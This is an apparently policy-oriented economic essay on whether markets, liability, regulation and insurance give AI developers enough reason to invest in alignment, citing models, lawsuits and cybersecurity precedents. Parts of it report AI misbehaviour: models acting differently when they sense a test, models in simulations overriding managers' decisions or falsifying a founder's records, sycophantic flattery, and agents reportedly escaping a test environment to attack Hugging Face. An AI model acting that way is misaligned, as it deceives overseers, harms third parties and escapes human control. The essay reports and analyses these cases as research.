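It is harder to say that competition caused the rapid progress in 2025. Developers also employ people who care about safety for its own sake, and some of the fixes, such as Anthropic's simple additions to its training data, were cheap. A developer would pay for fixes like those even if it bore only a quarter of the harm. That progress is therefore compatible with underinvestment.

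### Why deployers may buy more safety than their industry wants

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the commercial incentive to invest in safety. One provider trains a general AI model, and several competing deployers build it into their products. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may lose business or pay a penalty, but the provider bears none of that cost directly.

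The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over an access fee, adds safety training of its own, and competes for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b / N^β

where N is the amount of safety data used to train its chatbot. The term a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is the extra cost of accidents that training can prevent, and β measures how quickly more data prevents them. This has the same form as Gordon and Loeb's class I curve. The provider's data are less relevant to travel than the agency's own, so N = k + n^ρ, where k is the agency's data, n is the provider's and ρ is between 0 and 1.

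An agency that does its own training adds data until the last example costs as much as it earns:

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the cost of one example and A measures how much the agency's profit rises when its cost per sale falls.

Competition affects A because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can serve more customers, some of them taken from rivals. The agency gains when those customers switch, but the industry as a whole does not, so agencies buy more safety than would maximise their combined profit. The two online retailers that spent money to send robbers to each other had a similar incentive, but the agencies' spending also prevents accidents and lowers prices.

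The table applies Tsoy's formulas to five agencies, with β set to 1. In each row, 100 is the amount of safety data that would maximise the industry's profit.

| Similarity of the agencies' services, from 0 to 1 | Amount the agencies choose | Best for market welfare | Best when accidents also harm customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 120 | 138 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 153 | 158 | 212 |
| 0.8 | 191 | 176 | 239 |

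Market welfare is the companies' profits plus the benefit customers get from the service, excluding the harm that accidents do to customers. By that measure, agencies with very similar services spend too much on safety. The last column uses an extension of the model that includes this harm, assuming that customers lose as much from preventable accidents as the agencies do and are not compensated. The agencies then spend too little in every row, although the shortfall drops from 34 percent to 20 percent as their services become more alike.

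Adding competitors does not necessarily increase safety. With a similarity of 0.5, going from two agencies to five lowers the amount of safety each one chooses by about 17 percent, because each has fewer sales to spread the cost over.

### Why the provider may still do too little

The provider earns money from safety only through its fees. Suppose $1 million of extra training would save each of the five agencies $300,000, or $1.5 million in total. If the provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power, each agency's fee rises by half its saving, and the provider collects an extra $750,000. That is less than the training costs, so the provider does not do it. Together, the agencies could pay the full $1 million and still save $500,000, but they negotiate separately, so no agency has a reason to cover the provider's $250,000 shortfall.

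When the agencies do their own safety training, they make up for whatever the provider leaves undone. Total safety stays the same but costs more, because five companies are doing work one could have done for all of them. This remedy works only if deployers can retrain the model, and it would do little for a fault they could not detect or did not know how to fix.

Tsoy also sketches a version with several providers. Competition between them lowers access fees but doesn't change safety investment, because an additional safety example is still worth the same to an agency. The model therefore supports the idea that competing travel agencies will pay for safer chatbots, but gives much less support to Rinehart's argument, which is about rivalry between companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

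The model covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that AI does not let one company drive the others out of business. Companies racing to build AGI expect that the winner could do that, so Tsoy's results do not refute the race models.

### Standards, fines and subsidies

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for deployers' products has no effect if the products already meet it. A higher standard makes deployers do more training, and the provider does at least as much as before. If the standard applies to the provider's model instead, deployers may cut back their own training, but total safety never falls. A moderate standard for the provider's model can increase the industry's profit by making the provider do work that benefits every deployer. If either standard is too strict, deployers may stop using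 AI or the provider may leave the market.

Fines make preventable accidents more expensive. With β at 1, doubling the cost of these accidents to deployers that do their own training raises the amount of safety data by about 41 percent. A subsidy that pays half of the deployers' data costs has the same effect. Fines reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies require public money. A government could subsidise the provider and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

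These results assume perfect enforcement. They also differ from those of an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which weak regulation could backfire. That model had only one deployer and a different cost curve, so the effect of a weak standard depends on details that nobody has measured for AI companies.

### Alignment that customers do not notice

The travel agencies in Tsoy's model know what accidents cost them, but real customers often don't, especially when failures are rare. Suppose one AI agent deletes an important file once in every 100,000 tasks and another does so once in a million. A company that runs 1,000 tasks a year would wait a century, on average, to see the first agent fail. It has little reason to pay more for the second unless it trusts somebody else's safety scores. A developer whose customers run a billion tasks a year is better placed to notice the difference,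 because the first agent would delete about 10,000 files a year and the second about 1,000.

A developer can't learn about a catastrophe in the same way if there is no recovering from the first one. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks companies would have to make AI systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Customers would stop noticing the improvement long before systems became that safe, and Russell does not expect companies to reach that level without regulation.

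A model may also behave well only when it appears to be watched, and so could pass a customer's trial as easily as a developer's audit. Recent models often remark that they might be in a test, so Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios and added a filter to remove unrealistic details. This reduced such remarks by a median of 47 percent in Claude models, while most models misbehaved about as often as before. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code. A measure of how often the audits could be mistaken for real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, with no significant change in how often models cheated.

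Leike concludes that models' awareness of being tested contributed fairly little to the 2025 gains, at least for Anthropic's models. The experiments support his conclusion, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and even the improved audits could usually be distinguished from real use. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has built its own more realistic version of Petri to address this problem.

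Some customers want a model to harm other people. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder who had paid himself $35,000 while closing his startup asked an AI agent to tidy the company's files, including the line that recorded the payment. GPT-5.5 replaced that line with a vague reserve for closing costs, even though OpenAI's published rules require its models to refuse illegal requests.

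In another simulation, an AI agent at a research lab had objected to an experiment on another model, but its managers had decided to go ahead. If the agent then blocked or altered the experiment, it was overriding the people it worked for. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times in both simulations.

| Model | Runs in which it interfered with the experiment | Runs in which it tampered with the founder's records |
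|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 |

Grok 4.3 usually did what its user wanted in both cases, helping with the experiment and tampering with the records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with the records but interfered with the experiment in more than half of its runs. Claude Opus 4.7 seldom did either, so a developer can reduce both problems. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on these results, because they developed each scenario by testing it on particular models.

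A lab would probably stop buying an agent that ruined its experiments. The developer loses little when its agent helps to defraud investors, because the investors are not its customers. It may lose more if the case reaches the press, or if companies worry that their own employees will use the agent for fraud. But those pressures are weaker than the pressure from customers complaining that their software does not work.

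### When users prefer the less aligned model

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, is a harder case for the optimists, because people may notice it and like it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. It also reports experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

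Participants across the experiments nevertheless rated sycophantic answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were about 13 percent more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. But their experiments measured what people intended after one exchange, and customers might tire of flattery over several months. The critical model also disapproved of what users had done, so the experiments do not show how well a tactful but honest model would compete.

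OpenAI tested the preference on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes probably weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The results looked good in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update because users in the trial had liked it.

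Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four employees said that users in a trial of a new version of ChatGPT were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. Users immediately complained about the flattery, and one got the chatbot to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. The company decided by Sunday to withdraw the update and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

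The quick reversal is good evidence that customers can punish a fault when it is obvious enough to mock. They had less effect on milder flattery. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates, which included the March version the company had just restored, had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

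Competition did not always make models more flattering. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest sycophancy score in the first Petri trial. OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users liked the model. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusions. Outside researchers found GPT-5 safer for people in a mental health crisis.

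Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot.

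## Who bears the loss when an AI system causes harm

A developer with satisfied customers may still have to pay when its model harms one of them or a third party. The more of the loss it pays for, the smaller the externality and the resulting shortfall in alignment spending.

A company can be liable for all the harm it causes and still pay for very little of it. If one victim in ten sues, half of those win or settle, and the winners recover 80 percent of their losses, the developer pays for 4 percent of the harm. The best step in the worked example of alignment spending costs $10 million and prevents $40 million of harm, but it would save the developer only $1.6 million in damages. The developer would therefore fund no alignment work unless bad publicity or lost customers made up the difference. Courts can compensate for missing lawsuits by awarding more than the victim lost, but here each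 winner would have to receive 25 times the usual award. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation.

### Why software makers seldom pay

Most programs come with a licence that the customer accepts by clicking a button. It usually disclaims any promise that the program will work, excludes knock-on losses such as lost profits, and limits damages to the price of the software. American courts generally enforce these terms. In 1993, the construction company M.A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. The Washington Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Mortenson could recover no more than it had paid for the program.

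There is a case for letting software vendors limit their liability. A cheap program can be used in an expensive project, and the buyer knows how much is at stake while the vendor does not. The buyer can also take precautions, as when a builder checks an important bid by hand. AI companies use similar terms. OpenAI's consumer terms have limited its liability to $100 or the amount the customer paid over the previous year, whichever is greater.

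A licence does not bind people who never agreed to it, but they face other obstacles. Under the economic loss rule, American courts often refuse to compensate strangers who lost money through someone's carelessness but suffered no injury or property damage. When a criminal exploits a flaw, the vendor can blame the criminal. Courts have also often treated software as a service or as information rather than as a product, which kept victims from using strict product liability, where they would not have to prove that the maker was careless.

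Suing over a risk that has not yet caused harm is even harder. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses could seek damages for that error in federal court.

Bodily injury is the main exception, because a disclaimer rarely defeats an injury claim and the economic loss rule does not apply. For most of software's history, few programs could physically hurt anyone, so vendors rarely had to worry about such claims.

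### When firms had to report breaches

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law requiring firms to tell people when a breach exposed their personal data. The laws made breaches more expensive for firms, because a firm had to send letters, staff a call centre and often pay for credit monitoring, and it might lose customers. The laws did not make firms pay for the resulting fraud.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* that disclosure laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 percent. They used complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission in 50 states over 16 half-year periods, and adjusted for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They could not rely on counts of reported breaches, because the laws made firms disclose breaches they would previously have kept quiet.

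Romanosky and colleagues attribute up to 35 percent of identity thefts with a known cause to corporate breaches in their abstract. If the same share holds for thefts with no known cause, the laws reduced total identity theft by about 2 percent. The true effect on security may have been larger. As they explain, a law protected a state's residents wherever the firm was based. A national retailer that improved its security because of California's law would also have protected customers in states without one, which would have narrowed the difference between states with and without a law.

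Requiring firms to report to a regulator may work better than requiring them to report to customers. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari 2024) compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted average of states that had not yet adopted one. Basic disclosure rules and a right for victims to sue had small effects, but requiring firms to notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 percent. In 2025, California similarly required developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, usually within 15 days.

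Researchers disagree about whether breach notification laws changed what firms did. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* reports no decrease in the number or size of breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports significantly fewer breaches at affected firms, especially those that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. Affected firms were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to repair weaknesses in their IT controls. These appointments and repairs are better evidence that firms responded than the breach counts, because both studies count only known breaches and the laws also affect what firms reveal.

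Customers do not seem to have applied much of the pressure. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined weekly sales at 302 stores of an American retailer over the 20 weeks around its disclosure of a large breach, and found no evidence that revenue fell. The study covers only one retailer, but its breach was the kind that the laws' supporters expected shoppers to punish. Customers would have even less reason to punish a developer whose AI agent harmed only other people.

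### When shops had to pay for counterfeit cards

Payment cards provide a more direct test, because the liability itself moved on a known date. Until October 2015, the bank that issued an American card usually paid when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. From then on, if only one of the two had adopted chip technology, the card networks made the other pay. A shop therefore paid if it could not read the chip the bank had put in the card. If both had chip technology, or neither did, the bank still paid.

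Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, compared a year of transactions before the change with the year after it. Shops' fraud losses on in-person signature payments rose sixfold as a share of sales. Shops lost more than $9 to fraud for every $10,000 that customers paid by swiping a magnetic stripe, and about two cents for every $10,000 paid by chip.

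Many shops were slow to switch anyway. eWeek's *Retail, Certification Delays Slow Chip-Card Changeover* reports a survey in which 44 percent of merchants had chip terminals but only 29 percent used them. Some were waiting for the networks to certify their equipment. Others had worked out that fraud would cost them less than an upgrade. At the average loss rate, a shop with $500,000 of swiped sales would lose about $450 a year, and a convenience store selling $6 snacks would probably lose less. Still, the share of in-person credit and ordinary debit payments made with chips rose from under 5 percent in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022, according to Kansas City Fed figures compiled by Fumiko Hayashi.

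Counterfeiting itself did not consistently fall. The table gives the value of counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit card sales.

| Type of debit network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that traditionally use a PIN | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 |
| Networks that traditionally use a signature, such as Visa and Mastercard | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 |

The rate in Australia and France was about 10 cents in 2021. Hayashi suggests that criminals in the United States were copying magnetic stripes onto cards with deliberately damaged chips, so that terminals would read the stripe instead. Fraud with lost or stolen cards nearly tripled on the signature networks, from $1.60 to $4.50. A PIN would have stopped much of it, but those networks had not required one, and in 2018 they stopped requiring even a signature.

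Petrol stations did not face the new liability rule until October 2020, yet the share of their sales that banks charged back to them as fraudulent rose in the rule's first year. Hayashi and colleagues think criminals were exploiting magnetic stripes while they still could. Criminals left no similar group of American shops alone, so nobody can say how much of the move to chips would have happened without the rule.

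The rule probably helped spread one technology that everyone already knew how to build. It did less to reduce the total loss, because it rewarded shops for installing a chip terminal rather than for preventing fraud in general. Like the British banks that bought security modules to win disputes, firms facing liability may buy whatever protects them from paying. An AI law that excused any developer with a certificate from liability could have the same result, particularly since alignment has no equivalent of the chip terminal.

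### Europe's new rules and the American retreat

Moore lists two remedies that governments often combine: safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong, and liability afterwards. The European Union has adopted both for software.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets safety rules for most software and connected devices sold there. Products will have to be sold with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, which would have ruled out the cameras that the Mirai malware infected. Manufacturers must also supply security updates, usually for at least five years. Their duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting began in September 2026, and the main requirements apply from December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The act deals with attacks on products, so it mostly would not cover a model that pursued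 the wrong goal without an attacker's help.

The revised Product Liability Directive makes companies liable for damage caused by defective products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. A company cannot use licence terms to exclude its liability, and it can be liable for failing to supply a security update.

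These rules would help someone with a medically recognised psychological illness caused by a chatbot, but not most victims of a misbehaving AI agent. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or the loss of data that they did not use professionally. A hospital or software company that spent millions recovering from an AI agent's intrusion would have to rely on national law.

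In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that might have helped some of those victims. It applied to claims based on carelessness. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that the carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

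American policy briefly moved in the same direction as Europe's. In March 2023, the Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy called for a law that would stop software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract, while protecting companies that followed secure development practices. Congress did not pass such a law before the administration left office. In June 2025, President Trump cancelled a plan to make the government's software suppliers submit evidence for their security claims. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Trump has also encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may lead Congress to regulate them. For now, the liability of American AI developers depends mainly on older law, which judges have to adapt to AI.

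### Chatbots in court

The cases that have gone furthest involve people who died. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to rule that a chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, but did not disclose the terms. No appeals court has decided whether a chatbot is a product.

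In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. Within a month, the company was changing its safeguards for teenagers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by its response, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). A lawsuit can change a developer's behaviour long before a court rules, although the publicity may have mattered as much as the prospect of paying damages.

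Dozens of private suits followed, then suits by governments, including one Florida filed against OpenAI in June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including negligence and strict liability, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Altman personally liable. If it succeeded, executives could no longer assume that only the company would pay.

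On 14 October 2026, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main accusation as deception. The states allege that OpenAI called its products safe even though they encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. The states cite sycophancy, which users often like, as evidence that the company manipulated people to keep them engaged. They also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI replied that it has protections for teenagers that many competitors lack.

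States had already won $942 million from Meta with similar consumer-protection claims, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That is about 0.5 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

### Agents that harm strangers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Alignment work is meant to prevent this kind of accident, and Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's product. California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part, that OpenAI had missed earlier signs of their escape, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted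 to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

Bonta also argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments", but the remedies do not closely match those costs. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. California's unfair competition law also allows the state to collect up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on how a court counted violations, not on how much damage the agents did. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI up to $200,000. If the court counted every customer who had relied on a misleading promise, the penalty could reach billions of dollars.

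OpenAI told Boone that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

Bonta's other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. It is one of the few legal theories suited to diffuse harm, because a government can sue on everyone's behalf without tracing each person's loss. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a nuisance case that local governments in California had brought 19 years earlier over lead paint in homes. If an AI case took that long, the company would have replaced the model many times before it paid.

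Four advocacy groups had filed a broader suit on 12 November 2026. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They are not asking for damages, which private plaintiffs cannot recover under the Unfair Competition Law.

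Economists distinguish between how carefully a company does something and how much of it the company does. Damages make a developer more careful, and may also make it do less. A halt would directly limit how much it does. That could prevent harm that no company could pay for, but the public would also lose whatever benefits the new models would have brought. The groups therefore have to persuade a judge of much more than that OpenAI was careless in July.

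### Harms that stay out of court

The lawsuits so far have mostly involved an identifiable person who suffered a grave injury and left a record of what the chatbot wrote. That record makes causation easier to argue than it was for customers of British cash machines. Copyright cases have similar advantages, because an author can show which book a company copied and American law sets minimum damages. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, more than the states won from Meta, for downloading pirated books. The case did not concern alignment, but it showed that an AI developer will pay a large sum when victims are easy to count and their claims easy to value.

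Other harms are much less likely to cost a developer anything. A business whose agent deletes its files may have agreed to a cap on damages. The economic loss rule may prevent a stranger with only financial losses from recovering them. The target of a failed intrusion has to pay to check its systems, but the bill may be too small to justify a lawsuit. People who get slightly worse advice may never notice. When several companies' agents interact and together cause a failure, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers it unlikely that any developer would be liable, because nobody could establish which one caused it.

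The cases so far suggest that liability gives developers a strong reason to stop a chatbot from encouraging a teenager's suicide, and a much weaker reason to stop an agent from probing a stranger's network. Developers who respond to liability will spend their alignment budgets on the harms that get them sued. Some of that work will help prevent other harms, because a model that follows instructions more reliably should do so in many settings, but filters for conversations about self-harm would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment.

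### Insurers as regulators

A factory owner who wants fire insurance may have to install sprinklers first. Economists and lawyers have long hoped that insurers could regulate other dangers in the same way, since an insurer that will pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because the insured company no longer bears its own losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, examines when the insurer's influence outweighs the moral hazard.

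Insurance can lead an AI developer to take more care than liability alone would if its managers underestimate the risk. In a hypothetical case, a $10 million safety measure would reduce the developer's expected damages by $15 million, but its overconfident managers believe the risk is half as large as it is. They expect the measure to save only $7.5 million, so they reject it. If the developer buys full insurance at a fixed price, the managers have no financial reason to consider the measure at all. But if the insurer estimates the risk correctly and offers $15 million off the premium for adopting the measure, they will accept, because the discount is immediate and does not depend on their own estimate of the risk. This works only if the insurer can measure the risk and check that the developer has taken the precaution.

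For years, many cyber insurers sold policies on the basis of short questionnaires, with little data on which precautions prevented losses. After a wave of ransomware around 2020, they raised prices and began to require regular backups and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. This put pressure on policyholders to improve their security, but only after insurers had lost a great deal of money.

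Insurance has also made it harder to learn from breaches. After an incident, the insurer often brings in lawyers, who hire the technical investigators. In interviews, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing detailed reports or recommending improvements, because victims might use the documents in court. This reduced the insurer's costs but left the company less able to prevent another breach.

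Insurers responded to the largest losses mainly by withdrawing cover. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments attributed to Russia. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and the case later settled. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, now requires cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by states.

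AI insurance may be going the same way. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the small accidents seen so far, such as bad advice or faulty code, although few policies mention AI. Insurers have begun to add AI exclusions, and Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has prepared one for generative AI. Disasters are already largely uninsured. Policies almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the total payment for any single mistake. Under a policy with a $5 million limit per claim, a developer whose error led to 50 lawsuits would receive $5 million in total.

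Trout thinks a company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance cover, which would add about 1 percent to what a developer worth $1.8 trillion could pay. Insurance therefore cannot do much about the cap on what a firm can lose. Trout finds little evidence that the cap is a problem for the biggest developers, but he considers only losses that a commercial insurer might cover, and a disaster that cost trillions would far exceed those.

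Trout expects insurance to do little about ordinary product accidents. He thinks it could help most with disasters that harm outsiders, where managers are most likely to underestimate the risk. He prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. It would not have to underprice the risk to win business. It could fund safety research that benefits all its members, and each member would have a reason to want the others inspected.

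He doubts that this will happen by itself, so he proposes that governments require the largest developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. Developers could not insure themselves through a subsidiary, because then no outsider would check their work. The proposal would benefit his industry, but the history of cyber insurance supports his claim that a broad market of competing insurers would not be enough. It remains unclear whether any insurer could price the risk of misalignment. An insurer of AI disasters would have to set its first premiums without the kind of experience that fire insurers gained from thousands of fires.

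### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the share of the harm from known incidents that developers have paid for. Outsiders could start with OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control, but for each one they would need to know what the affected organisations spent on investigation and repairs, and how much OpenAI reimbursed. Bonta complains that the company has refused to give him detailed information about all of these incidents, so the figures may have to be disclosed in court.

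A court ruling on financial losses to third parties would also help. The largest gap in present law would close if American courts let a company like Hugging Face recover its costs from the developer of a runaway agent without proving that the developer was careless. Another round of confidential settlements would leave other developers unsure what they owe.

From 9 December, developers will face strict liability in Europe for injuries to individuals but not for most losses to businesses, which creates a rough natural experiment. If liability drives alignment spending, developers should reduce injuries to individuals faster than losses to businesses, and improve products they sell in Europe faster than those they sell only elsewhere. Researchers would have to separate the law's effect from that of publicity, which also gives developers more reason to protect individuals than businesses. They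 would also need to know how much developers spend on preventing each kind of harm, which companies seldom publish.

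## Whether buyers can recognise a well-aligned model

A developer that never has to pay damages might still invest in alignment to win customers. But the investment will win customers only if they can tell a well-aligned model from a poorly aligned one.

### An experiment with AI lemons

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) set up a small artificial market and hired 330 people online to use it. Each person made 30 decisions about whether a skin photograph showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins.

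Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and lemons only 15 percent. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label. The label helped but could mislead, because a third of the lemons scored well on accuracy despite poor training data. The systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

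The middle columns of the table follow from the design. The last column combines the groups with and without labels because labels made no significant difference to how often people used the AI systems.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Right answers from a random system | Right answers from a system with a high accuracy label | Decisions people handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
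| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55 percent of the time. A typical person facing three lemons should therefore have handed over every decision, and one facing nine should have handed over none. People did hand over fewer decisions when there were more lemons, but the change was much too small.

Labels helped people choose better systems. With three lemons, people who saw labels earned about 36 more coins per ten decisions. With six, they earned about 24 more, or roughly one extra right answer, which was enough to offset the increase from three lemons to six. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

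A final group of 30 people faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the one good system with certainty. They still handed over only 57.7 percent of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins, out of about 810 they could have expected by always using the good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, distrusted AI or wanted to stay in control.

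The experiment varied accuracy and data quality, not alignment. People learned at once whether each answer was right, whereas a customer may wait years to see a rare alignment failure. The lemons were also less accurate than a coin toss, which makes them easier to notice than most bad products. Because the sellers were simulated and prices never changed, the experiment could not show good sellers leaving the market, as they do in Akerlof's model. The experiment does suggest that simple labels can help buyers avoid products that would cost them money, if the labels are accurate.

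### When a seal attracts the wrong sellers

In a real market, someone has to check the labels, and the sellers with the most to hide may be the most eager to get a good one. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal. It compared TRUSTe's members with other popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to check for spyware.

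Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 percent of about 528,000 sites without the seal. Both rates are lower than those Anderson and Moore quoted in 2006. A seal should increase a customer's trust only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to have it, but 0.38 percent of the bad sites had the seal and only 0.17 percent of the good ones did. Bad sites were still more common among TRUSTe's members when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or asked visitors to fill in forms.

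TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It seems to have done little to enforce its rules after approving a member. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything in response. The Federal Trade Commission (2015) later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised between 2006 and 2013.

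The two organisations tested different things, which may explain part of the gap. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy, so a site could follow them and still send hundreds of emails a week. AI customers could make a similar mistake by taking a certificate for a well-documented safety process as proof that the model is safe.

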